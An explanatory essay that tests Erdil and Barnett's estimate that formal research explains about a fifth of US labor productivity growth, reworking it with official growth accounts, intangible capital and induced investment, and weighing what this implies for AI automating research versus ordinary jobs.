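# How much economic growth comes from research and development, and whether AI research is an exception

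## The claim and the terms needed to judge it

Research and development (R&D) is organized work to create new knowledge or find new uses for it. Companies, governments and universities fund it from research budgets, which statisticians can add up. This budgeted work is called formal research, to distinguish it from the tinkering and improvement that go on in any workplace. Economists have tried for decades to work out how much economic growth comes from formal research and how much from other sources, such as more machinery, better schooling and the spread of existing techniques. The answer now matters for forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI). If research drives most growth, AI could make people richer mainly by doing research, but if research drives only a modest part, AI may contribute more by doing ordinary jobs.

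In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*, published in early 2025, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett calculated that formal research accounts for only about 20% of the growth in US output per hour since 1988. They concluded that most of AI's economic value will come from broad automation, meaning the use of AI across ordinary jobs throughout the economy. The piece ran in *Gradient Updates*, a newsletter from Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI. The newsletter's posts give their writers' views, which Epoch AI does not necessarily endorse.

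### The view Erdil and Barnett opposed

Erdil and Barnett named three heads of AI companies as holders of the opposite view. One is Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) describes what powerful AI might do, if all goes well, in five areas: physical health, mental health, economic development, peace and governance, and work and meaning. Erdil and Barnett count three of these as research (biology, neuroscience and economics) and find no clear argument in the essay that AI would raise growth by spreading through the economy. That reading is slightly ungenerous, because Amodei's "dream scenario" for developing countries is growth of 20% a year, with 10 points from better economic decisions and 10 from the natural spread of technologies that AI helped to develop. That spread is diffusion, although research has to produce the technologies first.

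Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, spoke in an interview of AI curing all diseases and solving energy, and of "radical abundance". He has not changed his view since, and later forecast a "new golden era of discovery" within 10 or 15 years, with personalized medicine and new materials for fusion or solar power (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead*).

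Erdil and Barnett criticize Sam Altman of OpenAI, but his view partly matches theirs. In *Three Observations* (2025), Altman compared AI to the transistor, a discovery that spread to almost every part of the economy, which is close to their own picture. They objected to his statement that AI's effect on scientific progress "may surpass everything else", though they rendered "may" as "likely to". Altman made a firmer claim in *The Gentle Singularity* (June 2025), calling scientific progress "the biggest driver of overall progress", but the same essay also imagines robots that run mines, trucks and factories in order to build more robots.

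None of the three was trying to estimate how much growth comes from research, and much of what they promise would barely count as economic output. A cure, for example, can be worth far more to the patient than it adds to GDP. Erdil and Barnett ask the narrower question of which use of AI would add most to economic output.

### The terms, in an economy of bakeries

Suppose an economy consists of bakeries. In one year its bakers work 1,000 hours with 100 ovens and bake 20,000 loaves. Labor productivity is output per hour worked, so it is 20 loaves an hour. The next year the bakers again work 1,000 hours, but the owners have installed 5 more ovens and the bakers make 20,800 loaves, so labor productivity has risen 4%.

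Calculating how much of that 4% came from the ovens requires an output elasticity, which is the percentage rise in output when one input rises by 1%. If the elasticity is 0.4 for ovens and 0.6 for labor, the 5% rise in ovens per hour contributed 0.4 × 5% = 2 percentage points. This is the contribution of capital deepening, or growth in capital per hour worked. The other 2 points are growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which is output per unit of combined labor and capital. Statisticians can't observe TFP directly, so they subtract the contributions of the inputs from output growth and attribute the rest to TFP, a procedure called growth accounting. That remainder includes the effects of new technology, better organization, economies of scale and anything else that raises output without more hours or ovens.

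Now suppose one bakery had paid a chemist to develop a faster yeast. That bakery profits, and its rivals soon copy the yeast and bake more too. The rivals' gain is a spillover, a benefit of research that goes to someone who didn't pay for it. Suppose spillovers make up 0.5 of the 2 points of TFP growth. The other 1.5 came from sources outside research spending: bakers got quicker with practice, and an owner reorganized the night shift. The same spillovers then account for a quarter of TFP growth but only an eighth of labor productivity growth. Much of the argument about whether research is "small" depends on which kind of growth a writer means.

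Government statisticians do this for the US private economy outside farming. They weight each input by its share of total costs and add a term for labor composition, which tracks changes in the age, education and sex of the workforce. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026), labor productivity grew 2.0% a year from 1987 to 2025. Capital deepening contributed 0.9 points, labor composition 0.3 and TFP 0.9, which sum to 2.1 because of rounding. Capital per hour grew 2.5% a year over the same period, which implies a weight for capital of about 0.36, close to the weight of the bakers' ovens.

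### How Erdil and Barnett reach 20%

Their calculation uses the same official accounts for 1988 to 2022, when labor productivity grew about 1.9% a year and TFP about 0.8%. The bureau credits privately financed research with 0.2 points of the TFP growth. For public research, which makes up around a quarter of US research spending, Erdil and Barnett use a 2023 study by the economists Fieldhouse and Mertens, who attribute about a quarter of TFP growth to it, or about another 0.2 points.

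| | Points a year | Share of labor productivity growth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Labor productivity growth | 1.9 | 100% |
| TFP growth | 0.8 | 42% |
| Private research | 0.2 | 11% |
| Public research | 0.2 | 11% |
| All formal research | 0.4 | 21%, or about a fifth |

Erdil and Barnett themselves say that the same 0.4 points from formal research are half of TFP growth, which is the growth that more capital and a better-educated workforce cannot explain.

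The result is also less exact than it looks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the private figure to one decimal place, so the true value could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, and that rounding alone could put the total anywhere from 18% to 24%. Newer accounts, which run to 2024, show the same 0.2 points alongside labor productivity growth of 2.0%, so using them still gives a share of about a fifth. But the bureau also lists a further 0.1 points from research under capital deepening, because it treats research results as something a firm owns, much like its machines. Erdil and Barnett leave out this contribution, which would raise the share to about a quarter.

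They attribute around half of labor productivity growth to capital deepening and much of the rest to better management, the diffusion of knowledge and learning by doing (productivity gains from experience in production). The accounts have no separate entry for any of these last three. They may explain the part of TFP growth that nobody has credited to research, but showing that they do requires other kinds of data.

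Erdil and Barnett offer one cross-check. Capital deepening explains five times as much growth as private research does (50% against 10%), and the US spends about five times as much on capital investment as on research ($5 trillion a year against $1 trillion). The two ratios should match if both kinds of spending run into diminishing returns equally fast. However, the match proves little. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Contribution of Research and Development (R&D) to Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, the 0.2 points cover only spillovers, the gains that research brings to other firms. A company sets its research budget by what it expects to earn itself, so there is no strong reason for its spending to be proportional to other firms' gains.

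### Three main claims in one article

The article makes three main claims, and any of them could be true even if the others are false.

The historical claim is that formal research accounts for a small share of past growth. The relevant evidence includes growth accounts, causal studies of research spending, factory and firm records of improvements that came from outside research budgets, and comparisons between countries that do little research of their own. A small share could mean that research has little effect, or that the country does so little research that even very productive work adds little to total growth.

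Another is that automating work in general would raise output more than automating research alone. This is true by definition if "work in general" includes research. Barnett has since given a version that could be false, which is that automating research alone would raise output significantly less than automating the labor outside research. The relevant evidence is a set of output elasticities. In the Epoch AI article, Erdil and Barnett put labor's elasticity at around 0.6 and guess that research's is about a fifth of that, or 0.12. Even if they assume that research drives all TFP growth, its elasticity rises only to about 0.3, half of labor's.

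These elasticities compare equal percentage increases, but the US spends about 20 times as much on labor in general as on research labor. Suppose AI supplied extra workers equal to 1% of the general payroll. In ordinary jobs they would raise output by about 0.6%. In research the same workers would expand the staff by 20%, which at an elasticity of 0.12 would eventually raise output by 2.4%. The real gain from research would be smaller, because part of the 0.12 comes from laboratories and equipment, and it would take years to arrive. Even so, the ranking can reverse, and while AI workers are scarce, the next one may add more output in research. Erdil and Barnett's comparison fits best once AI can fill nearly every job, but elasticities describe the effects of small changes, and full automation is a large one.

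Erdil and Barnett support the comparison by forecasting that when AI can take over research completely, it will also be able to do most other jobs. Automating those jobs, they argue, would create much more value than automating research alone. They reviewed 14 tasks that a US occupational survey lists for medical scientists and judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for six of them, including only one of the five most important. The other eight require manual work, equipment or long coordination with other people. The best test of the forecast is the record of AI in actual use.

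The remaining claim is that AI research will not set off a software-only singularity, a runaway process in which AI improves its own software on a fixed stock of chips, the better software does still better research, and progress keeps accelerating. Erdil and Barnett consider this unlikely, mainly because AI research also needs computing power for experiments. They admit that the evidence is of low quality. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, describes disagreement about where such research leads. Some observers foresee a rapid acceleration, while others regard AI in research as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

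The historical 20% has almost no bearing on this last dispute. An AI system that improves AI software might in effect produce more AI researchers, whereas a chemist who develops a better yeast does not produce more chemists. The answer depends on how fast AI research gets harder as the software improves, and on how far extra researchers can replace extra experiments. If a runaway process did begin, the 20% would still be correct for the past but would lose most of its use as a forecast.

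### What the authors concede

Erdil and Barnett consider rising productivity and new technologies essential to long-run growth. They accept that a technology that fully automated research, and did nothing else, would probably add at least a few percentage points to annual growth, which is an enormous effect compared with labor productivity growth of 1.9%. But they expect more from broad automation, perhaps growth ten times faster than today's or higher, as a much larger economy reinvests its output. Both camps expect AI to transform the economy, but they disagree about which jobs it has to do first and which of them matter most.

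Barnett later clarified that the claim ranks formal research, not technological progress as a whole, below broad automation. Progress also depends on infrastructure, tools and the labor of people who build, test and install new things, and research budgets don't cover most of that. *Medical AI isn't the bottleneck to medical progress* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) gives the MRI scanner as an example. No amount of medical research could have put one in hospitals in 1925, because a scanner needs large quantities of liquid helium, sensitive radio electronics and cheap computers. Similarly, penicillin remained largely a laboratory curiosity from 1928 until wartime industry learned to ferment it at scale.

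Both cases count against medical research taken alone, but less against formal research as a whole, because the electronics and computers came partly from other laboratories. The clarification also makes the thesis harder to test. The more technological progress is credited to the surrounding economy, the more important it is to explain what made that economy capable of it, which a table of growth contributions does not show.

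Erdil and Barnett have since started a company based on this view, Mechanize, which they launched on April 17, 2025 with Tamay Besiroglu, a co-founder of Epoch AI. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, bet that the "lion's share" of AI's value would come from ordinary labor, and they estimated the market's size from the roughly $18 trillion a year that US workers earn. Dyos (2025), in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, reported that the launch drew an angry reception and that some critics questioned Epoch AI's integrity. Mechanize sells the leading AI developers training environments, which are simulated work tasks, for now in software engineering, with automatic grades from which a model learns. The founders therefore stand to earn more if AI developers prioritize ordinary work. That is a good reason to check their arithmetic against public accounts,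 as anyone can, though it doesn't show that the arithmetic is wrong.

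## How official statistics estimate the contribution of research

To get the 0.2 points of growth that it credits to private research, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adds up past research spending, assumes a yearly return on it and calculates how much extra output that return would produce. It does not measure how productivity responds to research.

### From spending to growth

The calculation starts with a research stock, which is the sum of past research spending, adjusted for inflation, minus whatever has gone out of date. *The contribution of R&D to productivity growth* (Sveikauskas, 1986) set out the method for the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Applied research enters the stock after two years. Basic research, which seeks knowledge without a particular use in mind, enters after five. Each year 10% of the applied stock drops out, while basic research stays in permanently. If a company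 spends $100 on applied research in 2010, the stock gains $100 in 2012, of which $90 remains in 2013 and $81 in 2014.

BLS keeps one stock for research that companies finance and another for research that governments, universities and other nonprofits finance. It then applies the same formula to each:

contribution to growth = rate of return × increase in the stock ÷ previous year's output

BLS's *Technical Note on Public R&D and Productivity Growth* (2012) gives assumed returns of 30% for private research and 10% for public research. A 30% return means that each extra dollar in the research stock raises yearly output by 30 cents.

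BLS's *Research and Development Contributions and Stocks in the Total Economy* gives the R&D stocks for 2015 and 2016, so anyone can redo the calculation for 2016. The tables omit output, but the published contributions are consistent with output of about $18 trillion.

| 2016, billions of 2009 dollars | Private research | Public research |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stock in 2015 | 2,343.0 | 2,843.0 |
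| Stock in 2016 | 2,397.6 | 2,934.05 |
| Increase | 54.6 | 91.05 |
| Assumed return | 30% | 10% |
| Extra output | 16.4 | 9.1 |
| Contribution to growth, in points | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Contribution if the return doubles | 0.18 | 0.10 |

Research of both kinds therefore added 0.14 percentage points to growth in 2016. This estimate is proportional to the assumed returns, so it would be 0.28 points if the returns were 60% and 20%.

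The private figure of 0.09 is lower than 0.2 partly because it covers the whole economy, where the same gain is a smaller percentage of a larger output, and partly because 2016 was a weak year. For private business outside farming, BLS's *Contribution (1987-2016) and Stocks (1960-2016) of Research and Development (R&D)* reports 0.14 points in 2016 and an average of 0.21 for 1987 to 2016, which shows that the 0.2 in the main accounts is not heavily rounded.

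Only an increase in the stock of research counts toward growth, and most research spending does not increase it. Companies' stock of applied research rose by about $42 billion in 2016, from $1,990 billion. If a tenth of the existing stock ($199 billion) depreciated that year, companies must have added about $241 billion of new research, about five-sixths of which replaced older research.

### Where the 30% comes from

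BLS chose the 30% rate after reviewing earlier studies of companies, industries and individual research projects. It applies the same rate every year, so its estimates don't measure whether research has become more or less productive. In 2010, as the economy recovered from recession, TFP jumped 3.3%, yet the estimated contribution of research fell from 0.23 to 0.15 points. The contribution averaged 0.25 points a year from 2000 to 2007 and 0.14 from 2007 to 2016. This average fell only because the research stock grew more slowly, at 2.4% a year after 2007 compared with about 5% between 1990 and 2007.

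Sveikauskas tested how much the other assumptions matter, using data for 1948 to 1982. The preferred estimate for those years was 0.14 points. Making the lag for applied research a year longer or shorter changed it by 0.01 points at most. The depreciation rate mattered far more. If applied research never went out of date, the contribution rose to 0.33 points, and if 20% of it went out of date each year, the contribution fell to 0.09 points. TFP grew 1.2% a year over the period, so research could explain from under a tenth to over a quarter of that growth, depending on the depreciation rate. Sveikauskas admitted that economists knew little about that rate.

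The 1986 article also says that the estimate covers only gains in the industries that do the research. It leaves out downstream gains, such as those to banks from better computers and to airlines from better aircraft, which Sveikauskas expected to be larger. BLS now describes its figure as the spillover from research funders to other firms in general, but still uses a 30% return. A later paper, *Spillovers, Linkages, and Productivity Growth in the US Economy, 1958 to 2007*, estimates a direct return of 22% and an indirect return of 37%. Together these come to almost twice the BLS rate, which gives some support to the doubled figures for 2016.

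There are also reasons to think that 30% is too high. *R&D and Productivity Growth*, a literature review by Sveikauskas (2007), repeats the economist Richard Nelson's objection that companies do the most research where the technological opportunities are best. Computer makers do a lot of research and have fast productivity growth, but nobody expects sawmills to match that growth by spending the same share of revenue on research. A study that compares the two industries will therefore attribute to research some of the growth that came from better opportunities. The measured return may also include gains from pilot plants, staff training and marketing, which a new product needs but research budgets leave out.

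### The return that companies keep

The 0.2 points cover only spillovers because growth accounting has already deducted the private return, which is what research earns for the company that pays for it. When a bakery hires a chemist to develop a faster yeast, the chemist's hours count as labor and the laboratory counts as capital, and the bakery usually pays about as much for them as it expects the yeast to be worth. Anything research adds to TFP is therefore a gain beyond the private return.

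Until 2013, the national accounts treated companies' research as a running cost, like electricity, and government research as consumption, according to the National Science Board's *R&D in the U.S. National Income and Product Accounts* (2018). This made the private return hard to see. In July 2013 the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates GDP, began recording research spending as investment, reasoning that research has an owner and stays useful for years (BEA 2013). The accounts now count research spending as part of output and the results as part of the capital that produces it. BLS made the same change in its own accounts, which is why they list part of the contribution of research under capital deepening.

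The main accounts round research capital's contribution to growth in output per hour, which Erdil and Barnett left out, to 0.1 percentage points a year. BLS's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector*, an index of the cumulative contribution, allows a more exact estimate. The index rose from 96.819 in 1987 to 100 in 2017 and 101.467 in 2024, an average of 0.11 points a year from 1987 to 2017 and 0.13 from 1987 to 2024. Between 1988 and 2022, the years Erdil and Barnett used, the average was 0.12.

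Adding 0.12 points to the 0.4-point estimate gives 0.52 points, or 27% of labor productivity growth instead of 21%. The added 0.12 points come out of capital deepening, so the correction does not shrink the unexplained part of TFP.

The two kinds of return need separate stocks because they fade at different speeds. In 1987 a drug company introduced the first commercial statin, a medicine that lowers cholesterol. Another company later took over the market with a better statin, and the first company's research stopped earning it much. But that research had shown that statins were safe and prevented deaths from heart disease, and every later statin depended on it. For this reason BEA assumed in its early estimates that research loses at least 15% of its value to its owner each year, while the BLS spillover stock shrinks by less than 9%. At those rates, research loses half its value to its owner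 within about five years, and the spillover stock takes about eight years to halve.

The 0.12 may be too low, because BLS weights research capital as if it earned the same rate of return as a company's other assets. Sveikauskas put the private return on research at about 25%, which is more than most machinery earns. Any excess return would be counted in TFP. Some of it may already be included in the 30% rate, though, because the studies behind that rate measured everything research returned beyond its cost.

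An older BEA figure of 0.20 points a year measures how much growth in research *spending* would add to GDP growth once research counted as investment, so it is not an alternative to the 0.12. If companies hire more scientists, GDP rises that year even if the scientists discover nothing. The figure comes from Lee and Schmidt (2010), *Research and Development Satellite Account Update*, and BLS cited it in 2012 for the years 1987 to 2007. It also includes government and nonprofit research. The yearly figures for business alone average 0.13, which is close to 0.12 only by coincidence.

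The two measures have diverged recently. In BEA's *Contributions to Percent Change in Real Gross Domestic Product*, research spending contributed 0.30 percentage points in 2022, 0.06 in 2024 and 0.05 in 2025. The contribution of research capital in the BLS index rose from about 0.1 in 2022 to 0.3 in 2024. By then, spending was adding little to GDP growth, but the accumulated stock of research was still growing quickly.

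In the newest official accounts, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) published in March 2026, private research looks more important than it used to. In 2024 it added 0.3 percentage points to labor productivity growth through capital deepening and another 0.3 through spillovers. Together these made up a fifth of that year's 3.0% growth, compared with about 15% for 1987 to 2024. A single year is weak evidence, since this measure also rises when working hours fall. Research capital seemed to add more than 0.5 points in the pandemic year of 2020, and then nothing in 2021. But the longer trend is also upward. For the whole economy, BEA (2026), in accounts it compiles jointly with BLS, attributes 0.12 points of yearly output growth to research capital from 1997 to 2021 and 0.24 points from 2021 to 2024.

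### Public research and double counting

The evidence for the 10% return on public research is much thinner. BLS relied on one study, by the economists Guellec and van Pottelsberghe de la Potterie, of 16 rich countries between 1980 and 1998. It implied that public research in the US returns about as much as private research, or 30%. BLS was reluctant to believe this, because much university research has no commercial purpose and large government programs, such as energy research in the 1970s, seemed to have achieved little. But military and energy agencies had also supported the early computer, the internet and the extraction of natural gas by fracking. BLS would have guessed 5% to 10% without the study, but raised the range to 10% to 15% because of it and chose 10%.

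At a 10% return, public research contributed 0.05 percentage points a year to growth in the whole economy from 1987 to 2016. If all the gains went to private business outside farming, it would have added about 0.07 points a year to that sector's growth. Erdil and Barnett instead use 0.2 points, a figure from Fieldhouse and Mertens that almost exactly matches the result of the BLS formula at a 30% return. Choosing 0.2 over 0.07 therefore means assuming that a dollar of public research does as much for other firms as a dollar of private research, rather than a third as much.

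These estimates are fragile. The same 16-country study reports output elasticities of 0.13 for business research and 0.17 for public research. If those held for the BLS stocks, which grew about 4.3% and 3.5% a year from 1987 to 2016, research would have added about 1.1 percentage points a year to TFP growth. Actual TFP growth was only 0.8% a year. The elasticities more likely don't carry over to a different country and period, though other forces could have held TFP back. BLS rejected this approach because research stocks grow faster than output, so a constant elasticity implies that the return on research keeps falling steeply.

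Adding together estimates of the gains from public and private research can also count the same gain twice. Suppose the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, discovers how a disease works, and a drug company spends heavily to turn the discovery into a medicine. An estimate of everything that public research causes will include the gain from the medicine, and so will an estimate of the return on the company's research. Sveikauskas argued that growth accounts should count only the company's part, since they credit the input closest to the output. For example, they credit the gains from a new machine to capital, even if laboratory research made the machine possible.

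That rule makes sense for accounting, but not for estimating how much growth would disappear without formal research. That estimate should include public research and subtract only its overlap with the private research BLS already counts. Nobody has measured the overlap in Erdil and Barnett's sum. If half of their 0.2 points for public research worked through that private research, the corrected total would fall from 0.52 to 0.42 points, or 22%.

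### Benefits that GDP misses

The public return is low partly because BLS was estimating the effect on measured output, and much public research is meant to do something else. BLS gives NIH research as its example of work that may not show up in measures of growth. If a treatment lets people live five years longer, GDP includes the price of the treatment and whatever the patients later produce and buy, but not the value of the extra years, because nobody sells them. GDP omits the value of cleaner air for the same reason. The standard productivity figures also exclude the output of governments and nonprofit institutions, so better care at a nonprofit hospital cannot raise them directly.

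The gap may show in the figures for single industries. Computer and electronics makers produced only about 1.5% of US output between 1997 and 2024, but BEA credits them with more than a quarter of all TFP growth. The chemical industry, which includes drugmakers, also does a lot of research, but its measured TFP fell. Statisticians can observe that a computer has become faster and adjust its price accordingly, but they have no comparable way to record that a medicine prevents more heart attacks. This could explain the difference, although pharmaceutical research may also return less.

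Counting the missing benefits would raise both the contribution of research and total growth, so the effect on research's share of growth depends on where those benefits came from. As a hypothetical example, if the accounts missed 0.5 points of growth a year and half of that came from research, research would account for 0.77 points out of 2.4, or 32%. The missing benefits matter a good deal for judging what research is worth, but less for Erdil and Barnett's claim, which is about economic output.

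### The share recalculated

The table shows how each choice changes the share of measured labor productivity growth attributed to research. The figures cover private business outside farming and use a growth rate of 1.9% a year. They include no deduction for overlap, except in the row that leaves out public research entirely.

| | Private spillovers | Return companies keep | Public research | Total | Share |
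| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Erdil and Barnett | 0.20 | left out | 0.20 | 0.40 | 21% |
| With the return companies keep | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.52 | 27% |
| With a 10% return on public research | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.39 | 21% |
| Private research only | 0.20 | 0.12 | left out | 0.32 | 17% |
| With both BLS returns doubled | 0.40 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.66 | 35% |

Erdil and Barnett omitted one part of the contribution and used a generous figure for another, but under official assumptions these two choices cancel out. Their estimate of one fifth is therefore a fair summary of the official method, although they calculated it differently. It isn't a measurement, and the growth data are equally compatible with one third.

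Research is unlikely to account for much more than half of labor productivity growth. If research spillovers explained all 0.8 points of TFP growth, adding the 0.12 points from the returns that companies keep would bring the total to 0.92, or 48% of labor productivity growth. The share could be higher only if something else reduced TFP growth, as construction did in these years, or if research also caused part of the capital deepening that the accounts attribute to investment.

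## Why growth accounts show immediate causes and not ultimate ones

Better technology makes machines more profitable, so companies buy more of them. Growth accounts record the extra machines as capital deepening, separately from the technology that made them worth buying. The accounts may therefore understate how much research, or anything else that raises TFP, contributes to growth. One common correction raises Erdil and Barnett's estimate of formal research's share of labor productivity growth from about a fifth to about a third.

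### Solow's decomposition

The economist Robert Solow worked out the method behind modern growth accounts in 1957. It splits output growth into three parts:

growth in output = α × growth in capital + (1 − α) × growth in labor + growth in TFP

Here α is the output elasticity of capital, and 1 − α is that of labor. Nobody can observe α directly, so Solow inferred it from prices, as Hulten (2001) explains in *Total Factor Productivity: A Short Biography*. Suppose a bakery keeps adding ovens until the last one brings in only as much as it costs. The bakery's spending on ovens then shows how much they add to output, and the elasticity of capital equals its share of income. If firms can charge well above cost, this equality fails and the TFP estimate is biased.

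Solow found that about 80% of growth in labor productivity came from TFP rather than from more capital per worker, a result Baily (2023) calls surprising. In the official US accounts since 1987, TFP makes up a little under half of labor productivity growth.

### How one gain in technology becomes two entries

Suppose α is 0.4 and a faster yeast lets the bakers make 3% more bread with the same ovens and hours. Each oven now earns more, so the owners buy ovens until they have as many per loaf as before. The first 3% of extra ovens raises output by another 0.4 × 3% = 1.2%. The owners then buy 1.2% more ovens, which add about 0.5%, and so on. The total increase in output approaches 3% ÷ 0.6 = 5%. A growth accountant would attribute 3 percentage points of this to TFP and 2 to capital deepening, although the yeast led to all 5.

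Economists can rearrange Solow's equation so that the induced ovens count toward TFP. Let *y* be growth in output per hour, *k* growth in capital per hour, *c* the improvement in labor composition and *t* growth in TFP. The standard version is:

y = αk + (1 − α)c + t

Subtracting αy from both sides gives:

(1 − α)y = α(k − y) + (1 − α)c + t

Dividing by 1 − α, which is labor's share of income, gives:

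y = [α ÷ (1 − α)] × (k − y) + c + t ÷ (1 − α)

Capital now counts as a source of growth only when it grows faster than output, and TFP growth is divided by the labor share. Both versions fit the data equally well and differ only in what they count as capital's own contribution.

With a labor share of 0.6, Erdil and Barnett's numbers change as follows:

| | Standard accounts, points a year | Share | Capital-output ratio held fixed, points a year | Share |
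| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal research | 0.40 | 21% | 0.67 | 35% |
| Rest of TFP | 0.40 | 21% | 0.67 | 35% |
| Capital and labor composition | 1.10 | 58% | 0.57 | 30% |
| Labor productivity growth | 1.90 | 100% | 1.90 | 100% |

The correction attributes less growth to capital, but it does not raise research's contribution relative to that of better management or learning by doing. If those account for the rest of TFP, their contribution also rises by two-thirds.

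It also raises the upper limit. If research explained all TFP growth, and the accounts also included the return that companies keep, research's share of growth would be about 80% instead of 48%. Under less extreme assumptions, the estimate of 0.52 points, which includes this return, rises to about 0.87 points, or 46% of growth. Both figures are slightly too high, because the capital share of 0.4 already includes some research capital.

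### What the 35% assumes

The calculation assumes that capital and output would grow at the same rate if only TFP changed, which is a standard result in growth theory. A country that invests more grows faster only until its capital-output ratio settles at a new level, because each extra machine adds less than the one before. Higgins (2023) calls high investment a "self-limiting path to growth" for this reason.

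US data support the assumption over long periods. Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, applied the rearranged formula to US private business from 1948 to 2013, when output per hour grew 2.5% a year. TFP accounted for 2.0 points, labor composition for 0.3 and the rising capital-output ratio for only 0.1. The ratio can matter much more over shorter periods. From 1973 to 1990, it contributed 0.5 of the 1.6 points of annual growth.

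*The Productivity Slowdown in Advanced Economies* (Fernald, Inklaar and Ruzic, 2023) found no fall in capital relative to output in the United States and five large European countries after 2007. This is evidence against the popular explanation that weak investment caused the productivity slowdown, because a credit shortage or some other obstacle to investment should have reduced capital relative to output. Capital and labor composition together contributed at least as much to growth after 2007 as they had between 1995 and 2007. Firms did add less capital per hour, as one would expect when slower TFP growth gives them less reason to expand.

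Other assumptions also affect the figure. According to Hulten, the correction is exact only if new technology acts like extra labor, as if each baker had gained another pair of hands, and is an approximation for other kinds of progress. Using the labor share implied by the official accounts, about 0.64 instead of 0.6, lowers the result from 35% to 33%. Since the formula only rescales the 0.4 points, any error in that estimate carries over to the 0.67.

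Hulten's own correction made an even larger difference. In US data for 1948 to 1966, TFP directly accounted for 34% of output growth, but for 64% once Hulten included the capital it had induced. A similar correction for Hong Kong, South Korea and Taiwan between 1966 and about 1990 raised TFP's share from about a third to nearly half, even though many economists had cited those countries as examples of growth through investment rather than productivity.

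### Technology that comes inside new machines

Even the rearranged formula attributes some technical progress to capital. Suppose an oven maker designs an oven that bakes twice as much bread as its old model and sells the new oven at the same price. Statisticians who adjust for quality will count each new oven as two old ones. The new design raises TFP in the oven industry, but the bakeries that buy the ovens seem to have much more capital, so their extra bread counts as capital deepening. If quality-adjusted capital grows faster than output, the capital-output ratio rises, and the formula counts that rise as capital's contribution to growth.

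This has probably happened in the United States. Jones finds that the price of equipment relative to other goods has fallen by more than two-thirds since 1960. Capital per hour has grown 2.5% a year since 1987, against 2.0% for output per hour. At the official capital weight, this difference amounts to almost 0.3 points of growth a year, and cheaper, better equipment may explain part of it. Fernald and colleagues accept that equipment prices can cause a trend in the ratio of capital to output, and claim only that the formula corrects "at least partially" for induced investment.

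Economists call this kind of progress embodied, because firms can get it only by buying new equipment. Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997), in *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, tried to separate it from progress that makes existing equipment more productive. They concluded that embodied progress accounts for "the major part" of postwar US growth. Hulten reports their estimate as 58% of TFP growth from 1954 to 1990.

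Other estimates are lower. Hulten's was about 20% for manufacturing between 1949 and 1983, and the economist Edward Wolff's was roughly 40% for the whole economy. Greenwood and colleagues also valued investment differently, by the consumer goods the same money would have bought. So the size of the effect is uncertain, though few economists would now put it at zero.

Embodied progress is a good reason not to treat capital deepening as mere accumulation, but it doesn't all come from formal research. Equipment also gets cheaper as the factories that make it gain experience and grow larger. Embodiment also makes investment more important in one respect, since a bakery has to buy new ovens to benefit from better designs. Its output can therefore depend on both the engineer who designed the ovens and the owner who paid for them.

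### Software, training and organization

Companies also invest in assets other than machines and research. A bakery chain might write software to schedule deliveries, train its managers or pay consultants to reorganize its kitchens. *Intangible Capital and U.S. Economic Growth* (Corrado, Hulten and Sichel, 2009) estimated what US companies spent on such intangible assets and added them to the growth accounts as capital. It counted any spending meant to raise output in later years, which excludes, for example, advertisements for this week's sale.

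On this definition, companies invested about $1.2 trillion a year in intangibles from 2000 to 2003, more than the $0.9 trillion they invested in buildings and equipment. Scientific research made up less than a fifth of the intangible total. Its measured contribution to growth was smaller still:

| Contribution to labor productivity growth, points a year | 1973–1995 | 1995–2003 |
| --- | --- | --- |
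| Software and other computerized information | 0.12 | 0.27 |
| Scientific research | 0.05 | 0.08 |
| Design, entertainment and other new products | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Brands | 0.04 | 0.08 |
| Training and organization | 0.13 | 0.27 |
| All intangibles | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Labor productivity growth | 1.63 | 3.09 |

Intangibles accounted for about 26% of labor productivity growth in the first period and 27% in the second. Scientific research accounted for only about 3% in each, and training and organization contributed about three times as much. This is some of the best evidence in the growth accounts for Erdil and Barnett's view that improvements outside research budgets matter more.

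But the comparison leaves out spillovers. The 0.08 points cover only what research earned for the companies that paid for it, and any benefit to other firms is counted in TFP. Training and reorganization can have spillovers too, but rivals can probably copy a published discovery more easily than another company's habits. The estimates also depend on rough assumptions. Corrado and colleagues assumed that scientific research loses 20% of its value each year, training and organization 40%, and brands 60%, but they admitted that economists know relatively little about these rates. If research has become cheaper as quickly as computers have, its contribution would also be larger than they estimated.

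Counting intangibles as capital shrinks TFP's share of growth from 51% to 35% for 1995 to 2003. It also lowers labor's share of income from about 70% to 60%, because the income from intangibles goes to their owners. If one holds the capital-output ratio fixed, TFP's contribution becomes 1.08 ÷ 0.60 = 1.80 points, or 58% of growth. That calculation treats spending on software and training as a response to better technology. Some of this spending clearly is, since a company that installs a new computer system has to retrain its staff. But a company can also reorganize without any new technology, and the accounts can't separate the two cases.

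### The causes behind the causes

In a 2012 note on public research, the Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges that growth accounting covers only "proximate influences", or immediate causes. This is why growth from a better machine is attributed to investment and not to the progress behind the machine.

In *The Rise of the Western World* (1973), the economic historians Douglass North and Robert Paul Thomas argued that innovation, education and capital accumulation are growth itself rather than its causes. They attributed growth to institutions, especially property rights that let people profit from productive work. In *Institutions as a Fundamental Cause of Long-Run Growth* (2005), Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson and James Robinson similarly distinguished proximate causes, such as investment and innovation, from fundamental ones, such as institutions, geography and culture.

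If capital deserves less credit for growth because technology induced it, research also deserves less credit to the extent that something else induced the research. Companies spend more on research when they have larger markets, better-educated applicants and patents that courts will enforce. An economy that grew for other reasons would also do more research. Calling research the ultimate cause of growth therefore requires a reason not to trace the causes back further, and a growth account can't provide one. Some growth models provide one by making new ideas the only source of lasting growth.

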